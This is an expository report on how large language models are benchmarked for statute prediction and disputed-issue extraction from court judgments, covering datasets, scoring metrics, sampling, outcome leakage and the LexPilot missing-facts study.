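# Benchmarking Large Language Models on Legal Reasoning: Predicting Statutes and Extracting Disputed Issues from Court Documents

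## Court judgments, legal benchmarks and the two tasks

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for measuring how well a computer program handles legal work. Here the programs are large language models such as GPT and DeepSeek, which are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in text. Writing good legal questions from scratch takes a lot of lawyers' time. Using court judgments takes less, because courts publish them in great numbers and each one already contains a problem (what happened and what the parties want) and a worked answer. A researcher can hide the answer, give the model the problem, and compare the model's output with what the court wrote.

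This report covers two such tasks. In statute prediction, the model reads the facts of a case and names the statutory provisions that apply to it (numbered rules such as articles or sections). In dispute extraction, the model lists, classifies or summarises the disputed issues of a case, which are the points that the parties disagree on and the court must settle to reach a decision. Chinese benchmarks call such a point a focus of dispute. Both tasks are related to judgment prediction, in which the model predicts the court's decision on the charge, the sentence, or whether a claim succeeds.

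Each test question, or item, has an input (the text the model sees) and a gold label (the answer the benchmark counts as correct).

### The parts of a judgment

Chinese judgments suit these two tasks because they follow a set layout. Under Article 155 of the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)*, a written judgment must contain the cause of action (the legal type of the claim, such as product liability), the claims, and the facts and reasons in dispute. It must also contain the facts the court found, the law it applied and why, the outcome, and the time limit and court for an appeal. Under Article 159, the public may inspect judgments that have taken effect, with exceptions for state secrets, commercial secrets and personal privacy. Researchers usually collect them from China Judgments Online, the official national repository.

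*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese civil, criminal and administrative judgments, divides each document into six parts: header, background, findings of fact, reasoning, judgment (the order itself) and footer. In a product liability dispute used as an example in *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the claimant bought a freezer, alleges that it was defective, and wants compensation. The defendant denies the defect, disputes that it caused the loss, denies fault and refuses to pay. All of this belongs in the background. The findings of fact set out what the court accepts as proven about the freezer. The reasoning explains which rules apply and how they bear on the parties' arguments, and the order either requires the defendant to pay or dismisses the claim.

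For dispute extraction, the input is the two sides' statements, and the gold label is a list of questions: was the freezer defective, did the defect cause the loss, was the defendant at fault, is the defendant liable? For statute prediction, the input is the facts, and in the simplest design the gold label is the set of statutory provisions the court cited in its reasoning.

| Part of the judgment | What it holds | Role in statute prediction | Role in dispute extraction |
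|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Court, case number, parties | Sometimes input | Sometimes input |
| Background | Claims and defences, or charges | Sometimes input | Input |
| Findings of fact | What the court accepts as proven | Input | Usually hidden |
| Reasoning | The court's legal analysis | Hidden | Source of the gold label |
| Cited provisions, within the reasoning | Names and numbers of the rules applied | Gold label | Hidden |
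| Order | Who must do or pay what | Hidden | Hidden |
| Footer | Appeal rights, signatures, date, seal | Unused | Unused |

Designs differ slightly in what the model receives and what it must write. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil litigation, gives the model the parties' arguments and the cause of action along with the proven facts when testing whether it can predict provisions. Hu and colleagues give the model the header, background and findings together, have it write the full reasoning and order, and then extract both the provisions and the disputed issues from that text.

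Gold labels for cited provisions are easier to obtain than those for disputed issues, because a provision has a title and a number that a program can copy from the judgment. Xie and colleagues point out that judges do not always list the disputed issues and may merge them, split them or leave them implicit in the argument. They therefore had legal experts write down the issues in each case, which produced 1,303 issues for 430 cases, or about three per case.

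In 2009 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued rules on what Chinese courts may cite; a journal of Chinese law published them in German as *Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zum Zitieren von normierenden Rechtsschriftstücken* (2012). The legal scholar Wang explains in *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*, an article on the review duties of civil judges, that under these rules a civil judgment may not directly cite administrative rules or lesser administrative documents, although the judge may rely on them in the reasoning after checking that they are lawful and valid. An administrative judgment may cite administrative rules directly. The provisions formally cited in a civil case can therefore omit a rule that mattered to the outcome, and a gold label copied from those citations will omit it too.

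### Precision, recall and F1

A case usually has several cited provisions, so an answer can be partly right. Suppose the court cites provisions A, B, C and D, and the model names A, B and E. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct: two of three, or 2/3. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found: two of four, or 1/2. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

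$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The ordinary average would be almost the same here (0.58). The two measures differ more when precision and recall are far apart, because F1 is low if either one is low. A model that cautiously names only A has perfect precision and a recall of 1/4, so its ordinary average would be 0.63, but its F1 is 0.40. A model that names forty provisions to catch all four has perfect recall, a precision of 1/10, and an F1 of about 0.18.

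The example is typical in size, since the judgments in ChJGBench cite 4.68 provisions on average. Hu and colleagues compute F1 for each case and average over all cases. They convert different names for the same statute to a standard form, then count a match only when both the statute and the article number agree. A predicted provision that is off by one article therefore gets no more credit than one from an unrelated statute. All cited provisions count equally, whether they decided the dispute or only supported a procedural step.

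Scoring disputed issues requires an extra step before this arithmetic. Two sentences can describe the same issue in different words, so a person or a program must first match the model's issues to those in the gold label.

### Codes and precedents

Statute prediction makes most sense where courts base their decisions on numbered rules. China, Taiwan and South Korea all have civil-law systems, in which the main body of law is written in codes. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023), who built the Chinese benchmark *LawBench*, say they did not simply reuse American or British tests because Chinese judges must base their decisions on statutory articles. Their benchmark therefore needed to test understanding and applying those articles more than studying earlier cases.

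India differs from the other countries. Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026), whose *PROSLEX* dataset contains Indian Supreme Court cases, describe it as a civil-law system with elements of common law. It is usually described as nearly the reverse, a common-law system inherited from British rule, in which precedent is binding but criminal law is codified. Statute prediction depends on the code. In one *PROSLEX* case, three men carrying farm tools tried to cross another man's land, and when he stopped them, they beat him to death with axes and part of a plough. The gold label is sections 147 (rioting) and 302 (murder) of the Indian Penal Code. An item from a civil-law country could have the same format.

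The code can also be an international treaty with numbered articles, such as the one the European Court of Human Rights applies. ECtHR-B, one of the earlier datasets that Adhikary and colleagues list, draws on that court and has 10,000 cases and ten possible labels.

In the United States, the decisive authority is often an earlier judgment, so a list of statute sections would omit much of what the court relied on. The nearest American equivalent of statute prediction is therefore predicting case citations. The technology company Phala built one such test, LegalCiteBench, from 1,000 American opinions of the past decade. Models must recover, complete, check and correct citations from memory. According to Phala Network's *Legal Citation Benchmark* page, the test was built because existing ones often concentrate on codes, while American law relies heavily on precedent. Relevance is also not the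 only consideration in using a precedent. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), which now covers research up to July 2026, lists the source's rank, binding force, jurisdiction and current validity among the conditions for a sound legal conclusion. These conditions apply to statutes too, but a precedent's binding force depends on which court decided the earlier case and which court is now deciding.

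The contrast is one of degree, because China's Supreme People's Court designates some judgments as guiding cases. According to Stanford Law School's *BREAKING NEWS* bulletin on the court's detailed rules, if a pending case resembles a guiding case in its basic facts and legal questions, the judge should refer to the guiding case's main points and explicitly mention the case in the reasons for the decision. A gold label made up only of provisions leaves out any guiding case the judge relied on.

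### The legal syllogism and the four-step scheme

The legal syllogism is an old model of how lawyers combine rules and facts. The major premise is a legal rule, the minor premise is the facts of the case, and the conclusion is the judgment. In the freezer case, the rule might be that whoever supplies a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes. The facts are that the defendant supplied a defective freezer and the defect caused the claimant's loss, so the defendant must pay. Statute prediction fits this structure because the researcher gives the language model the minor premise, and the language model has to supply the major premise.

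However, the syllogism starts from premises that someone has already settled. Xie and colleagues summarise objections to it from Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1897 to Giovanni Sartor in 2009. Legal rules often allow competing readings, the parties may contest the facts, and deciding which facts are relevant takes legal judgment. In the freezer case, the defendant disputes the minor premise at several points. Before a court can apply the syllogism, it must identify which parts of it are contested, and these are called the disputed issues.

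Law schools teach a four-step scheme for legal writing called IRAC, which stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion. The writer states the question in dispute, gives the rule that governs it, applies the rule to the facts, and draws the conclusion. Dispute extraction tests the first step, statute prediction the second, and judgment prediction the last. None of the three directly tests application, the step where a lawyer shows that the facts meet each condition of the rule.

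How much a model must apply the law to name the right provision varies a lot between cases. Section 302 of the Indian Penal Code sets the punishment for murder, while section 304 deals with culpable homicide that does not amount to murder. Choosing between them means checking the facts of a killing against the legal definition of murder, which amounts to applying the law. If the facts describe a plain theft and only one article on the list concerns theft, matching the words may be enough. Benchmark designers influence how much application is needed through the labels they allow. Adhikary and colleagues wanted clearly distinct provisions, so their experts kept section 302 and left out section 304. A model tested on their dataset therefore never has to choose between the two.

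### From trained classifiers to whole cases

Research on these tasks began well before language models could follow instructions. Early systems were trained classifiers, programs that learn from thousands of labelled cases to choose from a fixed list of provisions, charges or outcomes. Some applied standard statistical methods to the words of the case, and later ones used neural networks. One of these networks picked out the most relevant articles of law and used them to predict the charge. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) notes that much of this work was limited to criminal cases or a few types of case with a clear yes-or-no outcome, even though civil and administrative cases make up 69.4% of court cases in South Korea and as much as 84.1% in the United States.

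In 2023 Fei and colleagues included article prediction and dispute identification among the 20 tasks in LawBench, and ran 51 language models on it. Each model received an instruction in ordinary language, with at most one example, and had to produce the answer. The article task used facts from criminal judgments, while the dispute task used claims and responses from civil ones, so the results could not show whether a model that identified the dispute in a case would also find the law that applied to it.

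In their January 2026 survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues argued that exam scores and correct outcomes are not enough, because a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps. The benchmarks of 2026 address this problem in two ways. Some use more expert labour to create the gold labels. For PROSLEX, lawyers mark the passages that make each provision applicable, and for LexIssue, they write out the disputed issues. Other benchmarks avoid splitting a case into separate tasks. JurisBench has a model work from the cause of action through the disputed issues and the provisions to the result, and ChJGBench has it write the court's reasoning and order in full. *To Judge or Not to Judge* (2026) introduced FocalLaw, a dataset of 1,000 Chinese civil cases that links the stages of each case through its disputed issues, and found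 that language models failed to use those issues when deciding the case.

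## Which cases are chosen and what the model is shown

These benchmarks all use published court judgments. Many disputes end without a decision, courts publish only some of their decisions, and researchers discard a large part of what remains. The facts in a test question have usually been selected too, because a judge wrote them after deciding the case.

### What public databases leave out

The share of cases that reaches a public database can be very small. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically identifying eviction cases and outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts*, searched the official Dutch database for disputes between landlords and tenants. The eviction judgments they labelled by hand, plus those they expected among the rest, total roughly 5,200 published cases for 2000 to 2020. Dutch courts decide nearly 20,000 eviction cases a year. If that yearly figure held throughout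 the period, a little over 1% of cases were published. The Dutch judiciary chooses which judgments to publish and does not fully disclose its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how the published cases differ from the rest.

The exceptions to public access in Chinese law, such as the one for personal privacy, probably remove some kinds of dispute more than others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of unpublished cases may bias ChJGBench for this reason.

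Databases of judgments don't include settlements. Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) note in *AnnoCaseLaw*, a dataset of 471 American negligence cases, that most such disputes settle before trial. Cases with an obvious answer seem especially likely to settle, since neither side gains much by paying for a trial when both expect the same outcome. If so, hard cases make up a larger share of court judgments than of a lawyer's ordinary work.

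Sesodia and colleagues narrowed the selection further by choosing mainly appeals. An appeals court accepts the trial court's facts and decides only whether a legal error affected the result, which suits a test of legal reasoning. Using appeals also avoids unpredictable juries and reduces the outcome to three labels (affirm, reverse or mixed). The cases come from Illinois, Arkansas and New Mexico because those were the states whose judgments the researchers could download in bulk at the time.

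Most benchmarks then filter for judgments that a program can divide into parts. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates, documents with missing parts and documents that their program could not split cleanly. They also required more than 100 Chinese characters in both the findings of fact and the reasoning. JurisBench's filter kept only 5.23% of its corpus.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, uses only first-instance civil judgments without counterclaims. The facts had to be between 500 and 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and the court had to state the disputed issues explicitly. Requiring explicit issues makes the gold labels more reliable, but it also favours cases that a judge found easy to organise. It excludes judgments that merge the issues or leave them implicit, and these may be the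 ones where finding the issues takes the most skill.

Researchers can also select cases by their answers. The Indian dataset ILSI, introduced in *LeSICiN* (2021), contains only documents that cite at least one section of the Indian Penal Code. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), it has more than 66,000 case descriptions but uses only the 100 most common of the code's 500-plus sections as labels. A model could therefore get a perfect score on ILSI without being able to predict any of the other 400 or so sections. ILSI also doesn't test models on facts to which no section of the code applies, a possibility a lawyer has to consider.

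### Balancing common and rare cases

A few types of case make up most of a court's work. The 36 causes of action in LexPilot cover more than 80% of all Chinese civil cases, for example. If researchers drew cases at random, they would get many loan and divorce disputes and very few of the rarer types. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the odds for ChJGBench. They first grouped judgments by type (civil, criminal or administrative) and by year, from 2019 to 2024. Within each group, they calculated the share $P(c)$ of each legal category $c$, meaning the cause of action in civil cases, the charge in criminal cases and the kind of dispute in administrative ones. They then flattened these shares and mixed the result with the originals:

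$$\tilde{P}(c) = \frac{P(c)^{\tau}}{\sum_k P(k)^{\tau}}, \qquad Q(c) = \lambda P(c) + (1-\lambda)\tilde{P}(c)$$

Here $Q(c)$ is the probability of drawing a case from category $c$. $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule flattens the shares, and $\lambda$ controls how much of the original distribution remains. Hu and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.5$, which takes the square root of each share, and $\lambda = 0.3$.

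Suppose a group has just two categories, with 90% and 10% of the cases. The square roots are about 0.949 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum gives flattened shares of 75% and 25%. The rare category's final share is then

$$0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.205$$

The rare category therefore rises from 10% to 20.5%, and the common one falls from 90% to 79.5%. The increase is proportionally larger for rarer categories. A category with 1% of the cases would rise to about 6.7% if a single other category held the remaining 99%. If either $\lambda$ or $\tau$ were 1, the sample would match the original shares. With $\lambda$ at 0 and $\tau$ close to 0, every category would have nearly the same chance of being chosen.

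Rebalancing makes the benchmark better at detecting weaknesses on unusual cases, but it changes the meaning of the average score. A model that scores 0.70 on the common category and 0.30 on the rare one would average 0.66 over the court's published cases but about 0.62 on the rebalanced sample. Only 0.66 estimates how the model would do on the published caseload. The rule can't correct for publication bias, because it only adjusts the shares of judgments the researchers already have.

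LexPilot includes 12 judgments for each of its 36 causes of action, so disputes over bankruptcy claims count as much in its results as divorces.

### Facts written after the decision

Once researchers have chosen a case, they usually include the court's findings of fact in what they show the model. In the freezer dispute, a judge who has decided for the claimant might write that an inspection found a faulty compressor and leave out a repairman's remark that pointed the other way. A model that reads this finding no longer has to work out whether the freezer was defective. In ChJGBench, the input includes both the parties' positions and the court's findings, so a model can read the defendant's denial and then the court's answer to it.

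Sesodia and colleagues distinguish explicit leakage, where the input includes the outcome, from implicit leakage, where it shows how the court applied the law. Implicit leakage seems especially relevant to statute prediction because judges have good reason to describe events in terms of the rule they are about to apply. A finding that someone "took the property secretly" may point to a theft provision even if the researcher has deleted every article number.

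A judge's findings also leave out most of the facts that turned out not to matter. A client telling a lawyer about the freezer might mention the rude shop assistant, the late delivery and the spoiled food, and might not know that the inspection report is important. Part of the lawyer's work is to pick out the relevant facts, but in the usual benchmark input a judge has already done this.

Dispute extraction is somewhat less exposed to this problem because its input is what the two sides claimed before the decision. However, when those claims come from the background section of a judgment, the input is still the court's summary of them.

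### Identifying, classifying and forecasting

Researchers have used the word "prediction" for three tasks. In identification, the program finds the outcome stated in the text. In classification, it reads a judgment with the result removed and assigns an outcome. In forecasting, it predicts the outcome using only material that existed before the decision.

The Dutch eviction study is an example of identification. Its simplest program recorded an eviction if the decision at the end of a judgment contained any of three Dutch words, meaning cancellation, eviction and leave. This was right in 86% of 912 cases, but it wrongly recorded an eviction in 103 of the 292 cases in which the tenant was allowed to stay. The word "eviction" would also appear in a ruling that eviction was not necessary. A trained classifier that read the last 2,500 characters reached 92% on a separate set of 350 cases. Identification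 of this kind is useful for collecting statistics about courts, and Medvedeva and colleagues present it that way, without claiming to predict outcomes.

Whether a task is prediction or extraction depends on what the model is shown. Sesodia and colleagues asked models to predict the result of an appeal from three versions of the same case. One had only the facts and the procedural history, another added the precedents the court relied on, and the fullest also included the court's application of the law. They describe using the fullest version as closer to extracting an outcome than to predicting one. Adding the precedents barely helped the models they tested in early 2025 (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro). When they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to summarise precedents from their citations, the models rarely gave more than the citation itself.

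*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) observed that most studies claiming to predict court decisions only classified judgments that courts had already made. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that only 12 of the 171 papers (7%) in a 2023 review by Medvedeva and McBride actually predicted court decisions, and that accuracy was much lower in those 12. The review's count predates the benchmarks of 2026.

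Most statute prediction is classification in this sense. This is less of a problem than it is for predicting outcomes, because the purpose is often to find the law that applies to some facts, whether or not a court has already ruled on them. For example, a lawyer may want to know which provision covers a defective freezer. The difficulty is that the model is given a judge's findings, whereas the lawyer has to work from a client's account and some documents.

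### How much leakage raises scores

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments and labelled each claim as a win, a loss or something else, such as an order to submit more evidence. The input for each claim was a few words naming it and a short summary of the facts, which a language model wrote under instructions to leave out the outcome.

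The instructions did not fully work. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law read the inputs for the 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them saw signs of the outcome in 289, or 25.6%. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the others. The exception used only single words, so it could not detect phrases such as "claimant failed to".

Watson and colleagues then took the best simple classifier, which counted three-word phrases, and changed which phrases it could use. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

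| Version of the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 phrases marked as leakage | 0.561 |
| Trained on all phrases, leakage removed from the test | 0.609 |
| Leakage removed before training | 0.616 |
| Law PhD students given the same inputs | about 0.51 |

A classifier given only the 200 suspicious phrases scored higher than the law students. Yet removing those phrases before training lowered scores by less than 0.01. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leakage when it is available but can use other signals when it is not.

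I would put limited weight on the second half of that conclusion, because the list of phrases is unreliable.

A language model, DeepSeek, picked the phrases. On a sample of 30, it agreed with a law professor 53% of the time and with a PhD candidate 67% of the time. The two humans agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the list missed many phrases that reveal the outcome, the retrained classifier could still have used them. The list also seems to include phrases that don't reveal the outcome. One of its strongest signs of a win is "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a claim about unpaid wages, and a worker could write it before any hearing.

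### Cleaning or replacing the judge's facts

The easiest remedy is to mask text that gives away the answer, such as article numbers in statute prediction or phrases about the result in judgment prediction. Masking works well for text with a fixed form, such as citations, but it can't restore facts that the judge left out. It also depends on someone recognising the giveaways, and the disagreement between Watson's reviewers suggests that even lawyers often can't agree on what counts as one.

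Another approach is to have a language model reconstruct the parties' pleadings from the judgment, as Xie and colleagues did for LexIssue. The model being tested then gets two competing accounts instead of one settled account, which suits dispute extraction. But arguments the judge never mentioned are still missing, and the reconstruction may introduce errors.

Researchers can also collect facts from the whole judgment, as was done for LEGIT, the dataset in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. This captures important facts that judges sometimes mention only in their reasoning. But the reasoning also explains the court's conclusion, so the facts have to be separated from that explanation. This is difficult. In the tribunal summaries, a quarter of the test claims had signs of leakage despite instructions to exclude the outcome.

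The best solution in principle is to use the documents the parties filed before the decision. Watson and colleagues say that researchers can rarely get these, including the Employment Tribunal's claim and response forms. They report that Medvedeva's team obtained such documents for the European Court of Human Rights, and that models performed worse on them than on summaries taken from judgments. Removing leakage may explain some of that drop, but so may missing information, since early filings don't always contain everything the court later considered.

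Paul, Dogra and colleagues (2026), in *ILSIC*, collected questions about Indian law written by laypeople rather than judges, on the grounds that real users are likely to write informally and without legal training. The collection covers more than 500 statutes and also includes court judgments. They tested models with and without examples, with retrieval (looking up outside texts and adding them to the input), and after further training. Models trained only on court judgments were ineffective on the lay questions. Training on judgments and then adapting the model to lay questions helped in some situations.

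That result is a direct reason not to assume that a score on facts written by judges carries over to questions written by the public. It applies most clearly to models trained on judgments, and less clearly to general language models trained on all kinds of text. Lay questions also have drawbacks. No court has decided them, so the gold label has to come from another source, and a short question may leave out the fact that determines which provision applies.

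### LexPilot: asking for the missing facts

LexPilot, published in October 2026, tests whether language models ask about important information a client has left out, as a lawyer would, and whether asking improves their predictions.

Zhang and colleagues first checked how much people leave out when they describe a case. They gave 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes per case to read the claims and facts of real civil cases. The students then wrote a request for legal advice from memory, as if they were the claimant. Each of the 50 cases had two disputed issues, and legal experts had marked the facts that mattered most to each issue. The law students included 86.6% of these key facts. The other students included 68.1%, although their texts were almost as long. This suggests that legal training helps people recognise which facts matter. Real clients may not forget as much,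 since they lived through the events and did not have to memorise them in two minutes.

Zhang and colleagues then gave requests with missing facts to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. In one, a farmer had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate some crops. The police mediated and both sides signed a document, and days later the neighbour took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 answered that the farmer could "absolutely sue" for the loss, without asking what the document said, though the farmer might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks. Across all requests, only 4.2% to 7.3% of the three models' answers explicitly mentioned that information was missing, while 34.4% to 41.3% predicted a result outright. Another 27.4% to 34.7% reasonably explained how the advice would change with the missing fact.

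For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used 432 judgments containing 657 claims. A language model turned each case into two conversations between a client and a lawyer, with the same number of turns. The complete version contains the full facts, while the incomplete version omits some facts that bear on the disputed issues. Two legal experts checked and corrected every pair. They also compared the remaining facts with the court's reasoning to make sure that the omissions prevented a firm conclusion.

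The models predicted whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. They did this under three conditions: from the incomplete conversation, from the incomplete conversation after asking the client up to three rounds of questions, and from the complete conversation. Another language model played the client and answered from the facts of the case.

The score is quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that compares a model's errors with those expected by chance:

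$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of claims for which the court's result was $i$ and the model's prediction was $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the predictions had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the results. With three possible results ($k = 3$), confusing "supported" with "dismissed" has a weight of 1, and confusing either with "partly supported" has a weight of 1/4. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

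| Model | Incomplete facts | After asking questions | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.504 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.484 |
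| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |
| LawLLM-7B | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.218 |

Every model scored highest with complete facts. Asking questions helped eight of the ten models, but the average gain was only 0.041, about a quarter of the gap between scores with incomplete and complete facts. Among the three leading models, Claude Opus 5 closed the largest share of its gap, about 40%. On average, scores after questioning were still 23.84% below those with complete facts.

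Models had difficulty both deciding when to ask a question and asking a useful one. The prompt required models to ask a question if an essential fact was missing and to predict the result otherwise. Claude Opus 5 recognised 83.6% of the incomplete conversations, but it also treated 38.7% of the complete ones as incomplete. When required to ask a question and given two attempts, it still failed to ask a relevant and answerable one in 25.8% of cases. Models had the most trouble with disputes about amounts of money, where the relevant facts may be scattered over many small figures.

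A further experiment separated the value of the missing facts from the ability to ask for them. Zhang and colleagues showed three models the key facts and had them write questions that would either recover those facts or avoid them. The same models then predicted the result from the finished conversations alone. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 with no questions, 0.557 with questions that targeted the key facts, and 0.386 with questions that avoided them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the same pattern. Even the targeted questions closed only a little over half of the gap between asking nothing and having complete facts, so missing information can't fully explain it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that how the conversation presents the facts may also matter.

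The simulated client was more cooperative than many real ones. In a check on 72 cases, it gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94.4% of direct questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried clients who were vague at first or who gave a wrong or partial answer and then corrected it. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the vague client and to 0.450 with the one who corrected an answer, and the other two models' scores also fell. In all these versions, the client's knowledge comes from the court's findings, so no client sincerely describes events that the court would later find did not happen.

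## Statutes the court cited, taken as the correct answer

Once researchers have chosen the facts to show a model, they need a correct answer to compare with its output. The easiest one to get is the list of provisions the court cited, which a program can copy from the judgment. This list is close to the law that applied to the facts, but not always the same.

### What the label contains

Let $C_d$ be the set of provisions that the program finds in judgment $d$, and let $L$ be the list of provisions that the benchmark accepts as answers. The gold label is then

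$$G_d = C_d \cap L$$

The researcher controls both sets. $C_d$ depends on which parts of the judgment the program searches and on the search pattern, which usually matches the word for "article" or "section" next to a number. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) searched the part that records the result in *CAIL2018*, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases. *LeSICiN* defines the label more loosely for ILSI, the Indian dataset, as the set of Penal Code sections cited in the case document.

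A wider search picks up provisions that had little to do with the decision. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* prints part of an ILSI test case in which a man asked for arrears of pay and pension. The gold label is sections 302 (murder), 452 (a form of house-trespass) and 34 (acts done with a common intention). None of these governs a claim for back pay, but the judgment mentions that police had once arrested him under them. The gold label for another test case includes section 498A (cruelty to a wife), although, according to the text, the accused had already been acquitted under that section.

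The label depends on the search, as an invented example shows. A prosecutor charges a man with murder, he claims self-defence, and the court convicts him of the lesser offence of culpable homicide. The facts also mention that he hid the body, but nobody raised this as a separate offence.

| Provision of the Indian Penal Code | Role in the case | In the label if the program searches the whole judgment | In the label if it searches only the result |
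|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302, murder | Prosecutor charged it, court rejected it | Yes | No |
| Section 100, killing in self-defence | Defence argued it, court rejected it | Yes | No |
| Section 304, culpable homicide | Court convicted under it | Yes | Yes |
| Section 201, making evidence disappear | Fits the facts, nobody mentioned it | No | No |

Naming section 201 lowers a model's precision under either search, although a lawyer might well agree with that answer. PROSLEX instead addresses this problem by having lawyers decide which provisions apply.

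### Alleged and violated articles at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights datasets separate the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that an applicant claims a state breached from those the court finds it violated. An earlier dataset recorded only the violations. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) added the allegations, producing about 11,000 cases with both. LexGLUE, a collection of English-language legal benchmarks, has a task for each. According to *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), a model is given the facts in both tasks and must predict the violated articles in Task A and the alleged articles in Task B.

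A citation shows that the court considered an article, but not how it ruled. Suppose a prisoner complains of an overcrowded cell under Article 3 (inhuman or degrading treatment) and of opened letters under Article 8 (private life and correspondence), and the court upholds only the first complaint. The label is Article 3 alone in Task A, and Articles 3 and 8 in Task B. A program that copied every citation would return both articles, because the court has to discuss Article 8 to reject the second complaint. It would probably also return Article 41, which allows the court to award compensation.

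Task A is harder because the model has to find the relevant articles and also predict the ruling on each. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), the violated articles are almost always a subset of the alleged ones. For some articles, the court also finds a violation in a high share of the cases where applicants allege one. A model can therefore do fairly well on Task A by recognising those articles, without learning what separates a violation from a failed complaint. To remove this shortcut, the paper proposes a third task that gives the model the alleged articles along with the facts, so it only has to decide which of them the state violated.

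Even the court's own findings are difficult to turn into labels. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) reports that earlier datasets wrongly label many cases as having no violation. Its new dataset uses keywords from a legal expert to identify no-violation cases, and contains 1,573 of them and 15,221 cases with a violation. It leaves out cases in which the court found the same article both violated and not violated. This can happen because one article may contain several requirements, and a label that gives only the article number can't show that a state met one and failed another.

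### Which provisions stay on the list

Xiao and colleagues started from 5.7 million Chinese criminal documents and kept 2,676,075 cases, each with a single defendant. They narrowed the possible answers to 183 articles by removing those that occurred fewer than 30 times and the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which they judged not to be tied to specific charges.

The first 102 articles include the rules on attempted crimes, accomplices and offenders who turn themselves in, all of which can change a sentence. If a thief surrendered to the police, the court may cite both the theft article and the surrender article, but the label in CAIL2018 will contain only the theft article. *LeSICiN* reports an average of 1.09 labels per case, so the task is mostly to identify the offence.

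A few offences also dominate. The ten most common charges cover 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%, so a model can have high accuracy while doing poorly on rare articles. A neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained reached 97.6% accuracy on the articles, but its macro-recall, which is the recall for each article averaged over all articles, was 21.8%. A simpler classifier based on word counts had a lower accuracy of 92.9% but a macro-recall of 52.4%.

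The competition held on this dataset used two versions of F1 to capture the difference. For article $i$, let $TP_i$ be the number of cases in which the model correctly named it, $FP_i$ the number in which it named it wrongly, and $FN_i$ the number in which it missed it. With $N$ articles,

$$F1_{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_i TP_i}{2\sum_i TP_i + \sum_i FP_i + \sum_i FN_i}, \qquad F1_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F1_i$$

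Unlike macro-F1, micro-F1 pools all the answers, so common articles dominate it. If 950 of 1,000 cases cite only the theft article and the other 50 cite only the arson article, a program that always answers "theft" has a micro-F1 of 0.95. Its F1 is about 0.97 for theft and 0 for arson, so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning team scored 0.958 on micro-F1 and 0.781 on macro-F1. The teams had about 1.7 million labelled cases for training and were tested on 35,922 newly published cases. They reported that handling rare articles was the main difficulty.

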